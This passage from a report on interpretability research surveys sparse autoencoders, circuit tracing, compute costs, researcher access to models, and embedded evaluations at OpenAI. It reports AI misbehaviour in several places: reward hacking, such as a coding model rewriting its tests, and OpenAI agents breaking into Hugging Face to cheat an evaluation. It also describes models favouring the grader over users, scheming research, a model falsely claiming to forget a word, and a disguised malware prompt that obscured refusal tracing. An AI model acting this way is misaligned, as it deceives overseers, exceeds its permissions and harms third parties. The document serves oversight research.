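Both teams built on an older idea. Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of work on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to relate the activity of brain cells to patterns in natural images. Researchers had applied a version of it to transformers by 2021. Unlike the researchers Casper had criticised, both teams credited the earlier work.

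### How a feature gets its name

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features without labels. To label one, a researcher collects the texts on which the feature is most active, guesses what they have in common and tests the guess. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model of early 2024, that was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence, so it did not represent spelling mistakes in general. It was also active when a program divided by zero, which involves no misspelling. They concluded that the feature represented errors in code.

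These tests show when the feature is active, but not whether the model uses it. So the researchers fixed the feature at chosen values while the model ran, which they call *clamping*. With the feature at three times its usual maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. With the feature at a large negative value, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

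No team can do this by hand for millions of features, so Anthropic had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well texts matched a feature's proposed name on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers tested four features they had chosen for being straightforward. The texts that activated these features most strongly matched the names very well, and those that activated them weakly matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The reverse check, whether a feature is active on *every* text that fits its name, was much harder because nobody has an unbiased way to generate such texts.

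Claude 3 Opus also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the features were significantly easier to interpret on average. For 82% of the features tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of them did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2

Many researchers had doubted that sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues trained three of them on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

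Larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features, which the researchers defined as features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, where roughly 12 million of the 34 million features worked.

The training data was only text, with no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers. Even so, the bridge feature was active on photographs of the bridge and on descriptions of it in Japanese, Russian and Greek. When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

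They also found features related to deception, flattery, bias and biological weapons, and warned readers not to overinterpret this. A model trained on many stories about betrayal can be expected to represent betrayal. The existence of such a feature matters less than when it is active and what it does.

In one experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot do that on request, but Sonnet replied that it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and said that it could not really forget it. The dictionary had helped to correct an untruthful answer through a feature nobody had thought to look for. But this was a single prompt, and the researchers had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering. They did try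 directions computed from the same few examples, but most of these directions failed to change the behaviour as intended.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows what a correct dictionary looks like. Templeton and colleagues could predictably reduce their loss by using more computing power, but the loss combined reconstruction and sparsity and did not directly measure interpretability, which was their goal. They had no principled way to decide how much reconstruction to give up for sparsity.

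They also believed that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in that one layer. Finding all the features in all layers with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. Huben and colleagues, by contrast, report that their method used orders of magnitude less computing power than training the original models. Both can be right, because finding the common features takes little computing power compared with training the model, while finding all of them would take an enormous amount. Rare concepts get their own feature only in a large dictionary trained on a lot of text.

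In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. Instead of penalizing active features, they kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the others to zero, which avoids the shrinkage in the example above. To measure what the dictionary missed, they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, and it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

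Google DeepMind aimed for breadth with its Gemma Scope project in the summer of 2024, which covered every layer of the open-weight Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The main collection has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Training used 4 billion to 16 billion tokens per dictionary. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind chose models that outsiders could also run, and it released the dictionaries for those models.

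Reading the results takes a lot of work too. In June 2026 Anthropic described autoencoders as a valuable but unwieldy tool for characterising worrying behaviour in its models. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Fellows at the company therefore tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversational turn before training an autoencoder on them. A model used as a judge rated the new features the better description of the turn 77% of the time. They were less useful than single-token features for identifying the right turn out of ten (74% against 95%), because single-token features often reveal the exact wording.

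### Replacing neurons with transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but does not show how the network computed them, which is a serious limitation for studying circuits. A *transcoder* is a closely related model that imitates an MLP's computation. It learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, also using a large dictionary of rarely active features.

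Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all the layers of a model at once. In their *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads the activations at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $f^k$ stands for the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} f^{k}$$

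where each $W^{k \to \ell}$ is a table of learned directions. The advantage is that the resulting explanations are shorter. A model may strengthen the same idea in one layer after another, which would appear as a long chain of nearly identical features with a separate transcoder for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with one feature. On average, the path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones.

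Replacing a model's MLPs with the features produces a *replacement model*. Anthropic's researchers built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and another with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The first predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, since they were ones on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a replacement model that makes a different prediction half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

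The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for every prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between its MLP outputs and the features' approximation of them, and add that difference back as *error nodes*, which have no interpretation. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

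With the attention weights fixed, one feature's effect on another becomes a matter of multiplication and addition. If feature $s$ has strength $f_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then its contribution to $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature with strength 3 and weight 0.5, from a feature for capitals with strength 2 and weight 0.4, and from an error node that contributes −0.3. Its input is $1.5 + 0.8 - 0.3 = 2$, of which Texas supplied the largest part.

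An *attribution graph* shows these contributions for one prompt, from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. It can have millions of connections, so a program removes those with little influence on the answer. The usual settings keep about a tenth of the features and connected nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand. In one prompt, they grouped three features that responded to different forms of the word "digital", because it mattered only that the word begins with D.

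### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model may have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

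The attribution graph shows the model using two routes to "Austin" at the same time. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The other route is a shortcut that connects Dallas directly to the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and led Haiku to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led Haiku to name something that was not a capital.

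The more convincing test swapped features between two prompts. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not give this answer. The test follows the same logic as the earlier swaps in BERT and GPT-2, but the researchers did not have to specify in advance which intermediate step to look for.

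Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features computes the last digit of the sum, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Another estimates the size of the sum. Combining the two gives 95. This method is quite different from the rotation that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network trained only on addition.

The intermediate features are there for a mathematical reason. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, say $g(x) + h(y)$, and

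$$[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A model therefore cannot recognise "the sum is 5" in a single step and first needs features for particular combinations of digits.

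Arithmetic let the researchers check each feature against every possible pair of two-digit numbers, which exposed mistakes in how they had named the features. From ordinary text, for instance, they had taken the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". If such errors occur in addition, names like "harmful request" may also be wrong. Interventions on numbers also require care. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, it answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would have given.

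### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they aren't typical, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate of a quarter is an informal judgement by the people who developed the method.

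The largest omission is attention. Because the researchers fix the attention weights, their graphs show what information moved between words but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that an induction head found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt". Anthropic had already explained that mechanism in much smaller models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that the omission could count as a step backwards. They report many cases where it makes the graphs essentially useless, including some multiple-choice questions. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, added a way to explain attention weights through pairs of features.

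Errors can also hide the computation that researchers want to understand. The features for Haiku missed about 22% of the MLP outputs by the researchers' normalised measure. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and scrambled letters, almost all the graph's nodes at those words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how Haiku recognised the request and refused. This is discouraging for safety, because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write strange prompts.

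Features may also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for one feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. Spending more on computing to train a larger dictionary therefore improves the reconstruction but can make this problem worse.

Finally, the replacement model can produce the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. In tests on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature from the research model. Agreement was reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The shorter paths that make cross-layer transcoders attractive may contribute to this problem. If the original model passes an idea through several layers, a graph that shows it in one step is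 easier to read but less accurate.

Circuit tracing can explain some model behaviours in enough detail to predict the effect of an intervention, which is this report's criterion for an explanation. However, researchers cannot yet rely on it to explain a particular behaviour that someone is worried about.

### What the computing costs

For a sparse autoencoder, anyone can estimate the computing cost from three numbers. With $n$ features and activations of width $D$, the encoder and decoder have about $2nD$ parameters. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so with $T$ tokens the total is about

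$$C \approx 6 \times 2nD \times T = 12\,nDT$$

The main dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied is a good example of a project that a university can afford. It had 4,096 features, activations of width 512 and 8 billion training samples, so training it took $12 \times 4{,}096 \times 512 \times 8 \times 10^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. One of the smaller Gemma Scope runs, with 16,384 features, a width of 2,304 and 4 billion tokens, took about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

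Ameisen and colleagues published their own estimates for training cross-layer transcoders on the two smaller Gemma 2 models. They assume that an H100, a leading data-centre chip of the time, runs at half its maximum speed, or about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour. The table uses this rate throughout.

| Run | Features | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
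| Bricken and colleagues, main dictionary | 4,096 | 8 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.1 | Formula |
| Bricken and colleagues, largest dictionary | 131,072 | 8 billion | $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 3.6 | Formula |
| Gemma Scope, small run on the 2B model | 16,384 | 4 billion | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 1 | Formula |
| Gemma Scope, large run on the 9B model | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 400 | Formula |
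| Cross-layer transcoder, 2B model | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 210 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 9B model | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,844 | Ameisen and colleagues |

A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate output direction for each later layer, which averages about 13 per feature in the 26-layer, 2-billion-parameter model. Each feature also has one list of encoder weights, bringing the total to 14. The formula then gives $6 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \times 14 \times 10^9 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, very close to the published $3.8 \times 10^{20}$.

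These figures are lower limits because they leave out failed runs, trials with different settings, and the computation needed to produce the activations. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 2-billion-parameter model needs about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations to process 4 billion tokens, nine times as many as training the small Gemma Scope dictionary took. It makes sense to save the activations and use them for many dictionaries, but they take up a lot of storage. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (some 22,000 terabytes) of them, and estimated that Gemma Scope took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. At the rate in the table, this comes to around 35,000 H100 hours.

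At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the cross-layer transcoder would cost about $630 for the smaller Gemma model and about $11,500 for the larger one. A MATS fellow in summer 2026 had $12,000 for computing, too little for a second attempt at the larger model. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that cross-layer transcoders need far more communication between chips than ordinary transcoders, so a group without experienced engineers would probably not reach half the maximum speed.

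Outsiders cannot make the same estimate for Haiku because Anthropic has not published the model's dimensions. The company's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, which is six times as many features and over five times as many tokens as in the estimate for the larger Gemma model. If the two models had the same width and depth, Anthropic's run would have taken about 32 times as much computing, or 123,000 H100 hours. At the same hourly price, it would cost about $370,000 for one run on one of the company's smaller models.

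University researchers have nevertheless trained cross-layer transcoders, mostly with support from several sources. The acknowledgements in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) list the German research ministry, Canadian public bodies and Open Philanthropy. EleutherAI provided computing power for part of the work. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, had a similar mix of public and charitable funders.

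The cost of training also encourages groups to share. Once someone has trained a transcoder, many others can use it to make graphs for new prompts with little extra computation. In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs on open-weight models, which it announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Participants in its fellows programme had built the software with Decode Research. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode then published joint replications and extensions of the work on Neuronpedia, Decode's website for exploring features.

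## Which models and tools each group can study, 2023 to 2026

Anyone can download Anthropic's circuit-tracing software, but outsiders cannot use it on Claude. The questions they can investigate depend on how much of a model its developer has released or agreed to show them.

The table uses *reward hacking* as an example and lists questions about it that a researcher could and could not answer with each kind of access. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests its program has to pass. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training.

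| Access | A question it permits | A question it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | How often does the model cheat on these tasks? | Do its activations differ when it cheats? |
| Downloadable weights | Can a probe detect the cheating from activations? | Which training examples taught the model to cheat? |
| Weights, checkpoints and training data | When did the cheating begin, and which examples encouraged it? | Does the best commercial model cheat for the same reason? |
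| One company's internal access | When did the company's own newest model begin to cheat? | Do a rival's models learn to cheat in the same way? |

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, which the company's researchers detect with probes.

### What a public interface reveals

Researchers with access only to a model's prompts and answers can measure its behaviour and how it changes with the prompt, but they cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same answer. An example is the two routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

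Some interfaces have also returned the scores of likely next tokens, and these reveal more than one might expect. A model computes its scores $s$ by multiplying the last layer's list of numbers $h$ by a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$s = W_U h$$

There may be 100,000 scores, but they depend only on the $D$ numbers in $h$. Once a researcher has collected enough sets of scores, every further set is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent sets is $D$.

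Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and three prompts give the scores $(1, 0, 1, 1)$, $(0, 1, 1, -1)$ and $(2, 1, 3, 1)$. The third set is the second plus twice the first. If the scores for every other prompt are also a combination of the first two sets, then $h$ has two entries.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea in 2024 on two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage. They spent under $20 to find that the models' lists had 1,024 and 2,048 entries and to recover the final table, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder to use. The method exposed only the last step of the computation, so all the attention heads and MLPs stayed hidden.

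### Open models with a training history

Researchers can use probes, steering vectors and activation patching on models with downloadable weights. The finished weights do not include a record of how the model developed during training.

In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues released EleutherAI's Pythia, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI published the training data, trained models of different sizes on it in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each model.

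Apart from a few very early ones, Pythia's checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. That is close enough for many purposes, but not all. In Anthropic's models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If they form over the same range in Pythia, only one checkpoint, at 4.2 billion tokens, falls inside it. To look more closely, a researcher would have to retrain part of the model, which is possible because the data and code are public.

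Biderman and colleagues studied gender bias by repeating the last stretch of their models' training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less bias. Vig and colleagues had located attention heads that carry gender bias in GPT-2, but they could not have run this experiment because OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data.

Pythia is an old family of small models, and EleutherAI never trained them to follow instructions. The OLMo models from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, are closer to the models people use. Ai2 released the third generation in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, together with the data, code and checkpoints. The release also covers the later stages of training, including *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score.

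Goodfire used OLMo to study preference training, a stage in which developers show a model better and worse answers. According to Ai2, Goodfire's researchers predicted how this stage would change the model's behaviour and traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples. They then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. They could not have done this tracing with Gemma or Llama, because Google and Meta release those models' weights but not their training data.

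### Running models that do not fit in a laboratory

A researcher who has downloaded a model still needs chips with enough memory to hold it. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Pythia model takes up 24 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s holds 640 gigabytes, so the model needs two. At $3 per chip per hour, two servers cost $48 an hour, and a MATS fellow's $12,000 computing budget would run out after 250 hours.

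The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) spreads this cost over many users by keeping large models running on shared chips. It has served the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Bau leads NDIF at Northeastern University, and the US National Science Foundation funded it with $9 million in 2024.

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library from the same group. To patch an activation from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, for example, a researcher writes a few lines of code specifying which activation to save and where to insert it. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF's server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked for. Experiments don't alter the stored weights, so many people can share one copy of the model. This setup suits experiments on a few thousand prompts much better than training a large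 sparse autoencoder, which needs activations from billions of tokens.

A company could in principle offer the same service for a closed model without releasing the weights. Carlini's result suggests that the company would have to limit the values it returned, since enough of them can reveal parts of the model.

For smaller models, many researchers use TransformerLens, a library that Nanda wrote in 2022 and modelled on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. TransformerLens gives corresponding parts of different models the same names, so code written for GPT-2 small also works on Pythia with few changes. Neuronpedia requires no programming. Visitors can look up a feature in a web browser, read the texts that activate it most strongly and try steering a model with it.

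### What the companies release

In December 2025 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every size of its open-weight Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope. The collection also covers the versions of Gemma 3 trained for conversation, which researchers need to study refusals.

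Companies have also released tools for models they did not make. In January 2025, Goodfire published sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Besides its circuit-tracing code, Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for some open-weight models. These autoencoders describe a model's activations in ordinary text.

These releases let outsiders repeat a company's methods, but not its findings about closed models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. How much this limit matters depends partly on how different open-weight models are from the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average in general capability. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

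For interpretability, the practical gap is wider. Gemma Scope 2 appeared nine months after Gemma 3, when stronger open-weight models already existed. The strongest ones are also very large. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so its weights need around 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. Companies like Moonshot also don't publish their training data. An outsider must therefore choose between a nearly current model with few tools and no published training history, and an older or weaker one that has both.

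### Routes into the companies

Fellowships at AI companies give outsiders only limited access to the companies' models. In its call for 2026 fellows, Anthropic said that they would work mainly with outside resources, such as open-weight models and public interfaces. The company gives fellows money, computing and regular advice from its researchers. That advice is valuable because the researchers know which problems come up in models that outsiders can't see. More than 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows later took full-time jobs there, which give people access to Claude's internals.

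Employees have the fullest access, but they need their employer's permission to publish what they find. Hiring also draws people out of independent research. Geiger, who had run his own grant-funded group, co-wrote Goodfire's work on reward hacking.

Some outsiders have gained more access through joint papers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several projects with OpenAI. In one, the two organisations tested training that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming (pursuing hidden goals against the developer's wishes). In another, they found that as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly put the preferences of the grader that scores their answers ahead of users' instructions. A test of the finished model could have measured this preference, but not its growth during training.

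In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued more generally for access to unfinished models. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

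Companies also use models internally long before they release them, so a misaligned model could do damage before any outsider tests it. Some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion.

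### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start: Goodfire, Apollo, and the non-profit AI evaluators METR and Transluce.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of its arrangement with Goodfire. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers in OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main objective is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience and will use the findings to make models safer, while Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

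Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems. METR will study checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and records of the model's attempts at tasks, looking for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. No open-weight model comes with a record of training on this scale.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability but thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI's own wording supports his view. An assessor that reports mainly to the company whose models it assesses is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

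Goodfire's business ties complicate its position further. In April 2025 it announced a $50 million investment round that included Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The purchase that OpenAI explored, according to The Information, would have cost over $5 billion, more than four times that valuation.

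The talks covered a possible partnership as well as an acquisition. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reporting, Goodfire declined the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable another way.

Goodfire is therefore studying the models of a company that recently considered buying it, with money from that company's main rival. It also sells the software it uses for the analysis, so it benefits commercially from finding that the software works. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. These interests are a good reason for others to be able to check Goodfire's results, though they aren't evidence that its researchers will misreport anything.

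### How far the access falls short of an employee's

Critics quickly compared the arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers such conversations important because employees can point out what outsiders are missing.

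OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees.

Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the unedited reasoning that models write before they answer. Transluce did not claim that they would have an employee's access. OpenAI has to approve the staff and decides on any request for further access. OpenAI pays for the computing, but Transluce takes no payment for the work.

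*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month project. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models could act against users.

### Who decides which findings appear

In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller worries that the companies that sell AI models are also the main source of explanations for how the models work. When Anthropic published research on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, the page had a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller doesn't accuse anyone of inventing results, but is concerned that companies choose what to study and emphasise, and that a paper about a mechanism inside a model also suggests that its publisher has the model under control.

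In a 2023 report cited by Moller, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager wrote that outside researchers without access to a model's internals give up questions that need it. The public then hears about those questions mostly from the companies. The 2025 joint review led by Sharkey also warns about corporate influence on the field. Company researchers helped write that review, so its warning is harder to dismiss as an outsider's complaint.

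The case for company research is strongest where the work needs resources that others lack. A university would struggle to store the 110 petabytes of data that Gemma Scope 2 required, let alone give the results away. But companies are not the only source of access to models and training data. NDIF uses public money to give researchers shared access to large models, and a non-profit has published OLMo's entire training history. Goodfire, which had raised about $200 million, still used OLMo when it wanted to trace a behaviour to its training examples.

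Companies do sometimes publish findings that are awkward for them. OpenAI worked with Apollo on research which found that OpenAI's models increasingly favoured the grader over the user, and Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic admitted that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. Companies therefore don't bury everything unflattering, but outsiders cannot tell from these examples how many such findings go unpublished.

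The known restrictions indicate some of what public reports can leave out. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will see at least one. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

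Some of the same agreements let outside groups report these gaps. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report. Companies usually don't list what they left out of their own interpretability papers.

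The companies' strongest argument concerns access to particular models. Researchers can study reward hacking in OLMo, and what they learn may apply to other models. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and anyone who wants to examine their activations needs OpenAI's permission.

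## Interpretability methods tested against simple baselines, 2025 to 2026

When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, outsiders could test sparse autoencoders without paying to train them. Until then, researchers had mostly judged an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations and how easily people could name its features. An autoencoder can do well on both measures and still not help with a practical task. Templeton and colleagues had steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features but had not rigorously compared this with other ways of steering. In early 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods, and the autoencoders usually did worse.

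### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model towards them. Most of the team worked at Stanford, and Geiger was a co-author. They tested the methods on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features.

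In the detection task, a method had to decide whether a text contained a concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that included each concept, for less than a hundredth of a cent per text, and the methods that need training got 144 labelled examples per concept. The test set also contained texts that used a related word in a different sense, so a text for the Golden Gate Bridge might mention a dental bridge.

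For steering, Gemma had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model then graded the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that includes the concept and reads well but only partly follows the instruction gets $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. A zero for the concept, fluency or following the instruction makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

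The table gives averages over both models. The detection figure is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
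| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Subtracting one mean from another, the oldest way to make a steering vector, beat the sparse autoencoder at both detecting concepts and steering the model. So did ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns a single direction for both tasks. Counting words without looking inside the model also detected concepts much better than the sparse autoencoder, although this baseline benefits from GPT-4o-mini's repetitive writing. Asking Gemma to include the concept was the most effective steering method.

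Across hundreds of concepts, the linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. This result fits Belinkov's earlier warning that a probe can find information without showing that the model uses it.

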